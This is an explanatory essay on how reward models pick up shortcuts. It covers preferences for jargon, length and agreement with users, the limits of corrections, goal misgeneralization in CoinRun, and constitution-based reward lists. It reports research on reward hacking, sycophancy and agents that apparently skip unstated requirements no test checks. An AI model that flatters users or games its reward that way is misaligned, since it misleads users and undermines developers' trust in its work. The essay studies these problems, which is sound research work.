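In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested which features affect reward models' scores by having a language model rewrite answers to add one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. They compared the choices of four reward models with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs per feature. The models and the people disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists, which people also liked. A majority vote of three is noisy, so some of the disagreement may come from the people.

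The reward models were all trained on the same set of comparisons. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, judges chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's. The models apparently turned weak patterns in the data into strong ones, though an imbalance as small as 54.4% may not fully explain their preference for jargon.

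*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. On school maths problems, an older model, DeBERTa, favoured long answers, while several newer ones were more likely to score a wrong answer above a correct one if the correct one was wordy. The newer models' developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

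Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They kept only questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. The table shows how often the model then favoured the suggestion.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
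| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Without a suggestion, every model answered all of its questions correctly, so the first column would ideally be 0% and the second 100%. DeBERTa's low score in the second column suggests that the extra text disrupted its scoring in general, as well as pulling it towards the user's answer. The other models were clearly responding to the suggestion.

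Open-ended answers show a similar pattern. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a test of public reward models on questions that contain a misconception. Each question had 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The scores favoured correction on most questions, but a language model trained on these scores would still learn to repeat the user's mistake in many cases.

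### How well corrections work

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with new training pairs. They had GPT-4o add a feature, such as jargon, to a rejected answer, then trained the models to score the result below the answer people had chosen. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user, two features that the original models had not favoured more than people did. Because the added feature always appeared in the worse answer, the models could learn to penalise it everywhere. Similarly, BERT wrongly learned from counterexamples that passive sentences never imply the hypothesis.

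Fein and colleagues changed the reward models' internal activity without retraining them. They averaged the activity for long correct answers and for short correct answers, and scaled the difference to a vector p of length 1. They then removed that direction from the activity h for each new answer:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

This method reduced the effect of length and also worked for expressions of uncertainty. Accuracy on a general test of reward models hardly changed; for length, it fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method failed for agreement with the user, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. The models apparently encode agreement together with information they need.

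Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with RLHF and subtracted points for every token (word fragment) in its answers. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. The penalty may have raised confidence directly, since cutting phrases such as "I may be wrong" makes an answer both shorter and more confident.

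Lamparth and colleagues proved that a test on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction removed a shortcut or shifted reliance to another, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on which answers the language model produces after training, which may be unlike those in the test. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. For twelve of them, the papers reported better answers after the language model was optimised against the corrected reward, but did not measure enough of the other features.

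### The coin at the end of the level

A reward model is an imperfect record of human judgment, so a language model trained on it may fail because the reward is wrong. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ruled out that explanation by using exactly the reward they intended. They trained agents (networks that choose actions) to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level.

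When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end, sometimes collecting it on the way. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, hardly more than the baseline agent's 55.50%, and it ran past coins that were not in its path.

The training method uses an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers let the character pass through the end wall, the actor kept moving right in all 114 tests, away from the place the critic rated highest. The same training had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin, "move right" in the actor and "be at the wall" in the critic.

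Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go to it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. But a little variation was not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also used a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

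In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 tests. Both choices fitted its training equally well, so it probably followed colour because colour was more available than shape.

These experiments are strong evidence that a correct reward can fit several goals and that training may select the wrong one. But they used small networks and simple games, and the researchers arranged for the wrong goal to work perfectly in training. A language model starts with far more information about what people usually mean than these networks did.

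### What language models already encode

That knowledge gives a reason to doubt the premise that the easiest rule leaves out unstated defaults. If pretraining has already taught a model what people take for granted, a rule that includes those defaults may be easy to learn. In a 2023 post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argues that GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person and usually does what a user intends, even when the request, taken literally, means something else. Barnett concludes that it has become easier to specify human values in a form a machine can use.

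Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reply that they never expected a superintelligent machine to lack an understanding of human values. In a comment that Barnett quotes, Soares writes that "the hard bit is in making it care". The difference between understanding values and caring about them resembles the difference between a feature that a network encodes and one that affects its decisions. Barnett accepts that making a machine care remains a problem, but argues that the institute's writers had also said human values were hard to specify.

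Pretraining affects what a reward model learns, but not always in the direction the judges intended. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two language models, Llama and Gemma, on identical comparisons with identical settings. They then used each reward model to score every word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma version favored words about love and relationships. Narrowing this gap substantially took about 100,000 comparisons, and even then reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on the other two. Pretraining therefore determined what the comparisons left open, but the result depended on which language model the developers had chosen.

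*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether agents act on unstated requirements. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old documents to free up space without saying to keep active projects and files with no backup. The agent could identify these files by checking the simulated device. The best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. This score doesn't estimate everyday performance, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed. Newer models may do better, but those tested did not reliably meet unstated requirements.

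An agent that fails such a test may still be able to infer the requirement. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, suggests that agents may recognise an unstated requirement and skip it, because rewards based on tests give no credit for behaviour that no test checks. If so, better knowledge of what people want would not be enough, and developers would also have to reward agents for acting on it.

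### More varied judgments

Another reply is that preference data may not fit as many different rules as image labels do. A label such as "cow" gives one word about a picture, but a comparison between two answers can depend on accuracy, tone, safety and clarity, and a large collection of comparisons covers thousands of topics. With enough variety, most shortcuts should fail somewhere in the data. CoinRun supports this, since a few randomly placed coins were enough to make "move right" an unreliable rule.

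Variety helps only if it breaks the link between the shortcut and the preferred answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied comparisons from several datasets, yet judges had still favoured lists and slightly favoured jargon. More comparisons of the same kind would repeat those patterns.

Lamparth and colleagues also point out that two reward models can rank every pair of answers in the same order and still train different language models. If one reward model scores two answers 1 and 2, and another scores them 1 and 5, both favour the second answer. With β = 1, training with the first reward model multiplies the odds of that answer over the other by e (about 2.7), while training with the second reward model multiplies them by e⁴ (about 55). A benchmark that checks only the order would give both reward models the same result.

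Most of the newer reward models agreed with wrong suggestions less often than DeBERTa did, perhaps because they were trained on better data. But the three Skywork models shared a training process and still had rates ranging from 24% to 43%, so the language models they started from must also have mattered.

### Written principles

Developers can also write the defaults down. In its constitution for its Claude models, for example, Anthropic tells them not to be sycophantic, that is, not to flatter users or agree with them insincerely. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned this document into a list of 329 behaviours that a language model can score separately. They had three models rank answers according to the constitution, then calculated how much weight each behaviour had in those rankings.

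Sycophancy had a positive weight in Gemma 3's rankings, even though the constitution discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. So writing down a principle did not guarantee that a model would apply it. But the researchers could see the error in the list and correct it by changing one number.

In a test of the correction, models rated the same text after a user said they liked or disliked it. Models trained with a penalty on sycophancy changed their ratings much less. The penalty also worked on written arguments, although training had covered only poems and mathematical solutions. The user's opinion still had some effect on the ratings.

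The list also limited what a reward model could learn from biased judgments. Gaebler and colleagues altered a growing share of comparisons to favour jobs that matched gender stereotypes. As that share grew, language models trained with ordinary reward models gave more stereotyped recommendations, while those trained with the list changed little. None of the list's items recorded which gender a recommendation favoured, so a reward model using the list had no direct way to learn the stereotype.

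Written principles are therefore a good way to handle defaults that somebody has thought of. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot directly control a behaviour missing from the list, and that training may shift towards it. A language model also has to apply the principles, so whether an unusual answer counts as "sycophantic" still depends partly on what that model learned from examples.
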